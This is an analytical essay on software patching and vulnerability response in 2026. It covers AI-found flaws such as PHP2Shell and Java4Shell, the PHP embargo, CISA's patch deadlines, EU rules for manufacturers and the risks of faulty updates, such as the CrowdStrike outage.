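All of these methods produce better software, but owners still have to install it. Anthropic notes on its dashboard that "patched" means only that maintainers have released a fix. Suppose maintainers take two weeks to patch a flaw, Anthropic's average for serious ones, and owners then take 87 days to install the patch, Moody's median. The exposure lasts 101 days. If AI writes the patch in one day, the exposure lasts 88 days, only 13% shorter. Halving the installation time instead would shorten it by 43%.

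Claude also found a flaw in open62541, a library that industrial machines use to exchange data. Even if the library's maintainers fix a flaw quickly, the fix has to go through the maker of each device and then wait for a planned shutdown at each plant. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, since it plans to expand Glasswing by shifting its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

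AI agents could help install patches by searching for affected machines, testing the patches on copies and scheduling restarts. But owners have to be much more careful with agents than attackers do, because a hospital's agent could shut down a ward, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another one. In September Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that AI-assisted attacks would probably increase as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

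### Has the wave of attacks arrived?

The NCSC told organisations in May to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". On 3 November its head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Later that month Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, made the most pessimistic forecast, writing that within a few months "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure." Anthropic sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, so it could profit from the alarm, but its staff also see before most people what new models can do.

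Others thought the alarm went beyond the evidence. In October, Cisco Talos titled its third-quarter review "Discovery ≠ Exploitation". Sanabria (2026) had argued in September, in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, that most criminals had no reason to look for new flaws because they were doing so well with ones several years old. He had seen no increase in zero-day attacks, but he expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job for them.

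At a conference in August, Lindsey Cerkovnik, then responsible for vulnerability response at CISA, recalled a speaker who wanted to drop the word "vulnpocalypse" because it was inaccurate. Her own objection was that a silly name makes a serious threat sound unsolvable, and so makes people less likely to act. Someone can object to the word for that reason and still believe the danger is large.

When Horne spoke in early November, as in September, nobody had yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of discovered flaws. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, in several sectors, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new. The attackers had combined freely available hacking software with cheap AI models to work faster and try more targets.

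So far, AI has mostly helped attackers exploit flaws that owners had already failed to fix. Installing this month's 1,000 patches won't stop such attacks if an organisation still runs an unpatched copy of Log4j from 2021. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Most could start reducing their exposure at once. Patching within hours is realistic for a cloud provider but not for a plant that shuts down only once a year, where Clinton's warning could prove correct even if nobody finds another flaw.

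## PHP2Shell and Java4Shell: two emergency repairs in late 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a free language for building websites, released patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without a password. W3Techs, which surveys websites, finds PHP on 69.3% of those whose language it can identify, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Java4Shell, a flaw in Java, followed less than four weeks later. Calif, a small security firm that uses AI to search for flaws, found both PHP2Shell and Java4Shell.

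### A flaw first noticed in 2024

One of the PHP flaws was in how PHP handles running out of memory, and the other was in how it recovers from a serious error. Nearly every request to a PHP website depends on this code, so the flaws affected nearly every site, and a careless fix could have broken as many.

Calif's *php2shell* (2026) traces the history of the memory problem to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a related flaw. In 2020 somebody reported the new problem as a seemingly harmless bug. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP, and a developer fixing one of its findings noticed the first signs of danger.

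The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays developers to work on the language, explains what happened next in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Developers suspected that an attack was possible but couldn't find one. They drafted several repairs, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many extensions maintained by other people. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the repair stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure", and the team has begun to allow majority decisions. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action, which is a little harsh, since they did work on a fix.

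Postponing the repair was an ordinary decision while nobody could exploit the flaw, but in 2026 AI made it much easier to try. Even so, AI missed the danger at first. Earlier in the year the Foundation had worked with Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, to scan PHP with Claude Mythos, and Calif believed that every AI lab had already searched the code thoroughly. OpenAI then invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, a programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. Calif began on 30 July and had a first route to an exploit within days, after "asking the right questions" about Esser's old work. An AI search that finds nothing serious is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe, because someone who knows the program's history may direct the same kind of search better.

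### Ten weeks of preparation

Calif reported the flaw on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. The patches came out 71 days after the first report.

Much of that time went into the repair. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who works on security for the Foundation, explains that the same mistake could occur in many places, and missing one would mean another release.

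The rest went into distribution. The PHP project publishes source code, but most owners install a ready-made version from a Linux distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, or use an image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. Each supplier had to build and test its own patched version, so the Foundation sent the fix to distributors early, and OpenAI and Wiz contacted the large cloud hosts where the PHP team knew nobody. The team also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare, which prepared rules to block attacks on sites that hadn't patched yet.

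This was a big improvement on Heartbleed, when some operating system makers had a few hours' notice or none. A host that is ready on the first day can protect thousands of customers who would never have read the advisory. The firewall rules also protected some owners who couldn't patch.

The drawback was that many people knew the secret. Close to 100 vendors took part, according to Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). If each of 100 vendors independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that none would leak was 37%. With 20 vendors it would have been 82%, but far more owners would have had to wait for a patch.

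### Did the embargo hold?

| Time in October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16th | Chainguard, a supplier of software images, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw itself that night |
| 17th | An Amazon honeypot records an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell |
| 20th, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20th, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake and then deletes it |
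| 21st, 02:00–08:00 | Amazon records more attempts, apparently from several attackers |
| 21st, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes patched images |
| 21st, 13:40 | The PHP project releases the patches |

The Foundation says that the disclosure went well until 20 October, two days before the planned release. Amazon's record suggests that somebody outside the group knew of the flaw by 17 October. Both accounts can be true, because the Foundation was describing what it could see, and attackers usually hide what they know.

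In a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon says the attempt came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, so Amazon suspected an attacker rather than a researcher. It doesn't know how this person learned of the flaw, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

Either a private leak or an independent discovery would explain the attempt. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his company found the flaw in one night by giving a leading AI model a basic request to look for bad flaws in PHP. Chainguard did know that PHP was worth searching that week, but an attacker could have learned that from a rumour. Calif, OpenAI and Chainguard all found the same flaw separately in under three months, so it would be surprising if no attacker could.

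The events of 20 October are clearer. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the posts with the CVE numbers contained no technical details, but they drew so much attention that the Foundation moved the release from the 22nd to the 21st. It didn't release at once because distributors were still packaging the fix. Calif's video then revealed more, and the Foundation says the video sped up other people's work on exploits. The next attempts that Amazon saw began about six hours after the video and more than five hours before Chainguard published its images, so the images can't have prompted them.

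Chainguard's decision is still hard to defend. Lorenc says that other security companies had confirmed exploits in use. Adermann replies that those companies had seen only people probing and failing, and the Foundation knew of no working exploit when it released the patches. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it. Amazon's findings, published the next day, partly support Lorenc, since they show that attackers knew something about the flaw. But they don't show that any attack had succeeded, and Chainguard's images let anyone study the fix while most owners had nothing to install.

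The PHP team had reserved the right to release early if details became public or attacks began, in an advance notice that Redmond (2026) reproduces in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. But the team had no agreement with the vendors about who would judge the evidence. The embargo largely achieved its main purpose by giving the big distributors weeks to prepare, but it did not give defenders a head start over every attacker.

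### Who patched and who had nothing to install

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, some before the patches came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether it had arrived.

Some hosts finished quickly, including DreamHost, which had patched its entire network by the next day. Early progress across PHP as a whole was much slower. The security company Qualys found that owners had patched 199,000 of roughly 156 million installations in the first 12 hours, or about 0.13%, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026). At that rate, patching every installation would take more than a year.

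The pace almost certainly picked up later, because the 12 hours ended in the middle of the European night, before many scheduled updates would have run. The count may also miss some repairs, because Linux distributors often add a security fix to an older version of a program without changing its main version number. It isn't comparable with the Heartbleed figures, which covered popular websites after two days. It counts installations, and one may be a forgotten test copy, while a single patched server at a hosting company may run hundreds of sites. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, early coordination had not made most PHP installations safe by the time the news broke.

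Many owners couldn't simply update. The flaws affect every version since PHP 5.4, which came out in 2012, but the PHP project supports only 8.2 and later. It made an exception and published limited fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 as source code, which somebody still had to turn into an installable program. Owners running anything older had to hope for a fix from their distributor or a paid support company, or move to a newer version, which can break an old website.

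Greig reports that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, had an unsupported version, and the true share may be higher because servers don't always reveal their version. Only 85,000 had been on the newest release just before the emergency. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch, compared with the 23% that fitted Cyentia's figures for routine flaws.

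Some of the remainder is in old home routers, storage devices and business equipment whose control pages use PHP, according to Sanabria. He considered these low risk as long as strangers couldn't reach them, and advised owners to patch public websites first. That order makes sense in a busy week, but someone still has to patch the devices later.

Those who did patch had to patch again. Two days after the release, a third flaw became public. The Foundation said the flaw needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the fix for a routine release (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). On 19 November the project patched seven critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete fix in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Log4j's first fix in 2021 was also incomplete, but its users got a second patch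 within days.

### How PHP is paid for

Most of the web runs on PHP, but only a handful of developers are paid to work on it. Barnes names three, Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub, whom the Foundation pays full time and who did most of the repair. One count puts the number of full-time employees at one, probably because it leaves out contractors. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the people who handle PHP's security as a small group of volunteers and Foundation contractors.

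The reason is that nobody has to pay for PHP. A hosting company benefits from a security fix whether or not it helped to fund it, so each one can leave the bill to the others. The PHP Foundation depends on sponsorship and grants, and in May 2026 it said that contributions went mainly to developers working on the language (PHP Foundation, 2026). Separate grants funded security work. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, paid for the 2024 audit, and Alpha-Omega later paid for a new security team. An audit grant pays for finding problems, and the two years after this audit show that finding them does little good if too few people have time for the hardest repair.

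AI has added to the work. Between 1 July and mid-October, the security team published 15 CVEs and handled more than 100 reports, about seven per CVE, that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI tools help sort the reports, but a person makes every decision.

The Foundation hired one developer in July and another in September. The second, Daniel Scherzer, published the emergency release at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). Many large operators also depended on Ondřej Surý, who has a full-time job elsewhere and prepares installable versions of PHP as a volunteer. He told The Atlantic that the work would have taken longer without him, and that some administrators wouldn't have had the skills to do it themselves.

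More money would probably have helped. Dusch says the developers could put all other work aside in August because the Foundation pays them. The repair, which had stalled for two years, then took ten weeks. But by August they also had proof of an attack, which ended the argument over whether the fix was worth its drawbacks. A better-funded team that still needed everyone to agree might have stalled too.

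### Java4Shell

Java4Shell became public on 17 November. Calif reports that it found the flaw in one hour, wrote a first exploit in two more, and spent less than $200 on AI. The flaw is in Java itself, not in a single Java library as Log4Shell was. Banks, governments and manufacturers use Java for much of their internal software.

Java4Shell affects only certain versions of Java on certain types of processor, so an organisation with a good inventory could rule out many of its machines on the first day. An attacker also has to write a separate exploit for each application.

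The need for separate exploits is an obstacle to a worm like WannaCry, but AI makes it a smaller one. If each new application takes an attacker another two hours and $200, exploits for 50 popular applications would cost $10,000 and take about 100 hours of computing, which several agents could share. Later exploits might be harder than the first, or easier once the method is familiar. The need for separate exploits protects in-house programs most, since few attackers would bother with software that only one company uses. It doesn't help much if that company runs a power grid, because an attacker who wants to get into the grid will pay for the one exploit it takes.

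As with Log4j, many owners also had to wait for their vendors, because many products come with their own copy of Java. A flaw that Calif found in three hours can therefore leave a hospital or factory exposed for months, even if Java's maintainers release a fix promptly.

### Was October an emergency or an overreaction?

PHP2Shell was the most alarming of several AI-found flaws that month. Another, in a Google data-compression component, came under attack on 26 October. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

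Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell had reached the millions by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). Honeypots and sensors run from Delft recorded fewer attempts, but in more detail. By the morning of 26 October they had received over 50,000 requests from more than 600 addresses, and the pace was still rising. Of those addresses, 171 had gone beyond probing and were sending code for the server to run.

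Successes were much rarer. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 break-ins on a honeypot he had deliberately made easy to exploit. Palo Alto Networks first linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in. Dusch found that several exploits on social media worked only against a specially altered copy of PHP. In SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr answers "No" when asked whether reliable, indiscriminate attacks were happening.

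That article also says that nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation by the afternoon of 26 October. This was out of date within two days, because the security firm Dream had found traces of what looked like a Chinese campaign that used AI and took full control of 25 servers, some of them in a network linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. These are very few machines compared with 156 million installations, but each firewall protects all the machines behind it.

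People have explained the small number of known break-ins in four ways, and each implies something that researchers could check:

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Early coordination protected the main targets | Many break-ins among owners who got the fix late, few at hosts that got it early |
| The flaws are hard to exploit | Even the best private exploits fail on most ordinary unpatched servers |
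| The world was lucky | Those exploits work widely, and break-ins rise once criminals have their own |
| Attackers succeeded unseen | Close inspection of servers turns up break-ins that the owners had missed |

Coordination must have helped the customers of hosts like DreamHost. But it can't be the main reason the first week was quiet, because so many installations were still unpatched and attackers were not breaking into large numbers of those either. Firewall rules may have protected some of them, which would also be a benefit of coordination, but nobody has measured the effect.

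The difficulty of exploiting the flaws explains that week better. On a busy server, other visitors' requests keep disturbing the conditions the exploit needs, according to a Computerphile video that Tsai cites. Sanabria agrees that the flaws are very tricky to exploit. However, the security firm Trail of Bits has an unreleased exploit that its chief executive, Dan Guido, calls "production-grade". He says it works on servers with ordinary settings, even when they are busy. If he is right, attackers lacked time or skill in October, and better AI models will give them more of both.

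Sanabria seems to mean something similar when he writes that "we lucked out" so far. The teams with working exploits happened to be on the defenders' side and kept them private. He also cites research suggesting that public exploits are a poor guide to what criminals have, so it is not very reassuring that the ones on social media are useless.

Independent researchers could test the difficulty explanation fairly easily by running the private exploits against copies of typical websites, with realistic traffic, and publishing the success rate but not the method. To test the value of coordination, large hosts would have to disclose when they patched and how many customer sites attackers broke into. Insurers could supply similar figures for owners who patched late.

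To estimate how common hidden attacks were, investigators would instead have to inspect a random sample of servers that stayed unpatched for some time after 17 October. If they examined 3,000 and found no break-ins, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. Across the 5.1 million addresses in VirusTotal's analysis, that would still allow for up to 5,100 compromised servers. A sample can therefore rule out widespread hidden break-ins, but not attacks on a few hundred carefully chosen targets, which a government's hackers would be more likely to want.

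Patching at once was a good decision on the evidence available on 21 October, whatever happened afterwards. Defenders knew that Calif had a working exploit, that its video was circulating and that people were already attempting attacks, but they couldn't know how reliable anyone else's exploit would be. Many of the Year 2000 repairs were good decisions in the same way. Taking a public service offline is harder to judge, because it causes certain harm to prevent a possible one. The right choice depends on what the site does and what else an intruder could reach from it.

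Sanabria hoped that the hype had at least got security teams the support they needed to patch critical systems. It may well have, but managers who saw October as a false alarm will be slower to approve the next emergency repair. Many servers delete their logs after a few weeks, so the evidence that could show whether it was a false alarm is also disappearing.

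## Patch deadlines and faulty updates

Governments have tried to speed up patching by setting deadlines for owners. But an update can also disable the machines it is meant to protect, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024 and as the US National Security Agency (NSA) found in November 2026. This is likely to happen more often if owners spend less time testing.

### How a flaw gets a federal deadline

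In November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and owners can take a clear action, such as installing a patch. A published exploit alone isn't enough. The list began with about 290 flaws, and in 2026 it has grown by almost one a day.

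A directive issued at the same time, BOD 22-01, required civilian federal agencies to fix every flaw on the list. They had two weeks for recent flaws and six months for those with CVE numbers from before 2021, and CISA could set a shorter deadline in an emergency. CISA later usually allowed three weeks, but in July 2025 it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix network equipment. An agency that couldn't fix a machine in time had to take it off the network.

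Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The pressure on them was therefore more like the Y2K report cards than the fines Visa prepared for banks.

### Did the deadlines speed up patching?

The ratings firm BitSight, which scans organisations from outside, reported in 2024 that owners took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on CISA's list and 621 days to fix other flaws. Owners missed CISA's deadline for most of the listed flaws, though for most owners the deadline was only advice. Federal agencies met it more often than other organisations.

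Neither comparison shows that the list or the deadlines caused the difference. Attackers are already using the listed flaws, and each flaw has a known remedy, so owners would probably have fixed them sooner anyway. Federal agencies also differ from other organisations in staff, equipment and the help they get from CISA.

CISA published a better comparison in 2023. The share of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies, and by 31% at local governments and infrastructure operators, which were not required to comply. Suppose that without the requirement, federal agencies would have improved only as much as the others. Their share would then have fallen to 69% of its old level, but it fell to 28%, so on that assumption the requirement removed about 60% of the long delays that would have remained.

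That is decent evidence that binding deadlines help, but CISA was assessing its own programme, and agencies received new tools as well as a new duty. On the other hand, local governments could follow the list voluntarily, which would make the duty look less effective than it was. Researchers could test the effect of deadlines better with VulnCheck's longer list of exploited flaws. If agencies patch faster when CISA lists a flaw, but not when only VulnCheck does, the deadline is probably the reason.

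### Three days for the most dangerous flaws

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced this system with a new directive, BOD 26-04. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives AI as one reason, because attackers who use it may leave defenders less time between a patch and the first attack. The new deadlines depend on whether the flaw is on the list, whether strangers can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether success gives them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations:

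| On the list? | Publicly reachable? | Attack automatable? | Deadline if control is partial | Deadline if control is total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
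| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

Unlike BOD 22-01, the new directive can require an urgent repair before anyone has seen an attack. If a flaw gives attackers total control of a public server and they can exploit it automatically, agencies have three days to fix it, even if it isn't on the list.

Owners also have an incentive under the table to disconnect machines. If an agency takes that public server off the internet, its deadline moves from three days to 60. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* confirms that disconnecting a machine can change the deadline. The extra time lets an agency test the patch properly, if the public can do without the server.

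At the other extreme, agencies can leave many flaws until the next major upgrade, which frees staff for the urgent ones. But attackers may combine several postponed flaws into a serious attack, as Claude Mythos Preview could.

Where the directive requires an investigation, the agency has to check whether an intruder got in before the patch was installed. CISA's guidance sets a 72-hour timetable that starts when the flaw is listed. In the first two hours, staff decide which machines are affected. Within 24 hours, they copy the evidence and then install the patch. They copy first because restarting a machine erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder. They use the remaining time to examine the evidence and write a report.

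The deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how many agencies will meet them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It notes that a three-day deadline can be met only if a patch or other protection already exists, and that agencies may struggle to verify whether attackers can automate an attack. CISA tells agencies to contact it about special cases where a patch is very hard to install. Equipment that can stop only once a year will often need this exception, because even an unreachable machine has a 14-day limit once its flaw is on the list.

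Yet three days is slow compared with how fast attackers move. Suppose an agency patches 95% of its machines by the deadline, and the share still unpatched halves at regular intervals. Its patching half-life is then about 17 hours, far shorter than almost anyone achieves now, but 37% of the machines are still exposed after one day. Attackers first tried to exploit Heartbleed less than a day after it was disclosed.

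The directive doesn't cover private companies or national security systems, including the NSA's, but it will reach some companies through their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date. CISA (2026) recommends the approach to everyone, but a small water company without a spare server or a night shift can't meet a three-day deadline.

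### Europe's duties for manufacturers

An owner can't meet any deadline if the manufacturer has no patch. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, therefore puts its duties on the companies that sell products with digital parts, from baby monitors to industrial controllers. Its two main dates are:

| From | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report flaws in their products that attackers are using, and severe security incidents |
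| 11 December 2027 | Meet the security requirements for new products and provide patches throughout the support period |

A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. This duty also covers products already on the market, and it takes effect long before the other requirements apply to new equipment.

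During drafting, security experts objected that the law would have governments collect details of unpatched flaws, which a spy could steal or an intelligence service could use. The US review board had the same worry about China's reporting rule after Log4Shell. The final law lets the national team delay passing a report to other countries in exceptional cases. A delay means fewer people know about the flaw, but the team that first receives the report still does.

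From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell a product with a known exploitable flaw. They must provide free security patches, normally for at least five years, and list at least the product's main software components. Authorities can fine them up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules should reduce the number of new devices that lose support early, but they don't make owners install updates. For ordinary consumer products, the law requires automatic security updates by default, which users can turn off. It doesn't expect the same in industrial settings, where an update at the wrong moment could interrupt production, and it leaves medical devices to separate rules. The hospital scanners and plant controllers that already take longest to patch will therefore gain the least from the law for years.

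### CrowdStrike: one file on 8.5 million machines

Automatic updates can reach machines faster than any government deadline requires. On 19 July 2024, a faulty automatic update reached about 8.5 million Windows machines in 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel so that malware can't easily switch it off. If code in the kernel fails, Windows stops the whole machine, rather than closing only the failed program as it would with ordinary software.

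CrowdStrike sent out two kinds of update. Customers could delay new versions of its Falcon program, and many deliberately stayed one or two versions behind. They couldn't delay the small data files Falcon used to recognize new attacks, because those had to arrive quickly to be useful. CrowdStrike sent these files to all customers at once.

One such file required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the last piece, so Falcon had never needed to read it. The new file did require Falcon to read it, so Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. A fault in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the file through.

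The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had been switched off. It didn't help most of the machines that had crashed, because they loaded Falcon every time they started and crashed again before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each machine in a special mode, usually in person, and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations kept their keys on servers that had crashed too.

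At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, a year's work for more than 1,000 people. Some machines recovered after repeated restarts, and technicians found ways to repair the others faster. CrowdStrike said that 97% of its customers' Windows machines were running again six days later.

Parametrix, which insures companies against computer outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines alone put its loss at about $500 million after cancelling about 7,000 flights. The worldwide total must be higher than Parametrix's estimate, but nobody has measured it reliably.

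CrowdStrike's update disabled about 40 times as many machines as WannaCry, although it destroyed no files and nobody demanded a ransom. The company had put speed ahead of a trial on a small group of customers. The update wasn't a patch, and CrowdStrike wasn't rushing to close a particular flaw, but a faulty patch sent out the same way would do the same damage. Afterwards the company began releasing updates of this kind in stages and let customers choose when to receive them.

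### What caused the outages of November 2026?

Within six days in November 2026, computer failures stopped email for Microsoft's customers, grounded American aircraft and disrupted JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a site where people report outages, received 6.4 million reports in the United States in a week. Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch, but Downdetector's research chief saw the failures as "a bit of a coincidence" and said the trend was falling.

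The explanations from the organisations and officials support Warner in only one of the five cases:

| Date | Organisation | Cause given | A security patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in Windows that appeared under heavy load | Not given as the cause |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Probably a new router | No sign of one |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | Unknown |
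| 17 November | NSA | Installing a patch for PHP | Yes |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | Unknown |

Microsoft's failure was the largest. McMillan (2026) writes in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* that more than 450 million users couldn't send or receive email. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a defect affected a configuration of Windows used by its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same machines, and North American use was at its peak. The company says the service would normally have coped with this load, but the defect made overloaded servers stop responding. Planned maintenance can include patching, but here it only exposed an existing defect.

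An outage at the FAA, which runs American air traffic control, began at about 3:30 in the afternoon (FAA, *Nationwide Ground Stop*). Flights stopped for nearly five hours. The agency's working explanation is that a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, set off 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds (Hochstein 2026, *Incidents in the news*). Accounts differ on what was wrong with the router. The transportation secretary spoke of a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*), while King (2026), in *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*, describes a configuration mistake that overwhelmed slower legacy systems. The FAA then stopped installing new routers (Walker 2026, *FAA pauses tech upgrade linked to nationwide ground stop*). Modernisation is the lasting fix for systems too old to patch, but here it probably caused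 the outage.

JPMorgan Chase said that a software bug had delayed some payments and that it had no evidence of a cyberattack. It didn't say how the bug got there, so a recent patch is a possible but unproven cause. Apple also gave few details. *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) lists Apple Music and the App Store among the services that failed after an internal update, which could have contained security fixes, new features or both.

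The evidence is much better for the NSA outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the failure to PHP patching, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the same explanation to several other sources. The agency's statement mentions only "scheduled routine maintenance", which could include installing a patch. The network carries classified messages between staff, and NSA officials said that the agency's most important functions kept working. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the fault was apparently fixed by 20 November.

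Even in this case, haste may not have been the problem. The PHP project had released its emergency patches 27 days earlier, so the NSA had time to test them, unless it was installing a later correction. Nobody has said publicly whether the patch was faulty, clashed with the agency's own software or was installed badly. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, reports that on the evening of the outage CISA told organisations to patch the new Java flaw immediately. Administrators had to weigh that advice against news of the outage.

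Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the failures were distinct and had different causes (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). He also said there was no evidence of hostile activity. Hochstein lists four more failures from the same week, including one at the payroll company Workday, whose backup site unexpectedly wrote to its live databases. He found explicit reports of security patching only for the NSA. Some of the apparent cluster may come from increased press coverage, because the first few failures gave reporters a reason to cover problems like a hotel chain's login trouble.

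However, Hochstein also notes reports that Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that the outages were related to fixing flaws. The executives may know more about JPMorgan's bug than the bank has published. Patching could also have contributed indirectly. McMillan describes sleepless staff and an overwhelming number of updates, and tired people make more mistakes in all their work, including router installations. This explanation is plausible, but Downdetector's falling trend doesn't support it. To test it, organisations would have to publish how many changes they make and how many fail, so that researchers could see whether the failure rate has risen with the number of patches.

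### Releasing an update in stages

The usual protection against a bad update is staged release, in which the update goes to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. Suppose a vendor has a patch for a million machines and releases it to 1% of them, then to 10% in total, then to all of them, with a day between stages. Each machine installs the patch as soon as it receives it.

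| Stage | Patched machines | Machines broken if the patch is bad | Machines still exposed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1% | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Day 1 | 10% | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Day 2 | 100% | 1,000,000 | None |

If a vendor sends a faulty update to 1% of a million machines first and the fault shows within a day, the vendor can stop after breaking 10,000. But if the patch is good, 90% of the machines stay exposed until the third stage of the rollout, and anyone in the first 1% can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes.

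Whether a faulty patch or a delayed one is the greater danger depends on the odds. If a patch has a 1 in 200 chance of being faulty and each broken machine costs $600 to recover, releasing it to everyone at once has an expected cost of $3 per machine. Releasing it in stages reduces that to three cents, but leaves some machines exposed to an attack on the second day. If a mass attack that day has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would compromise a tenth of the exposed machines at $2,000 each, the added cost is $1.80 per machine. Staging is the better choice in this example because its total expected cost is $1.83 per machine.

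If AI raises the chance of a next-day attack to 10%, the added cost becomes $18, and releasing to everyone at once is much better. With these invented figures, it becomes the better choice when the chance of an attack passes about 1.7%. Real vendors don't know the odds this precisely, but they can see that AI is raising them.

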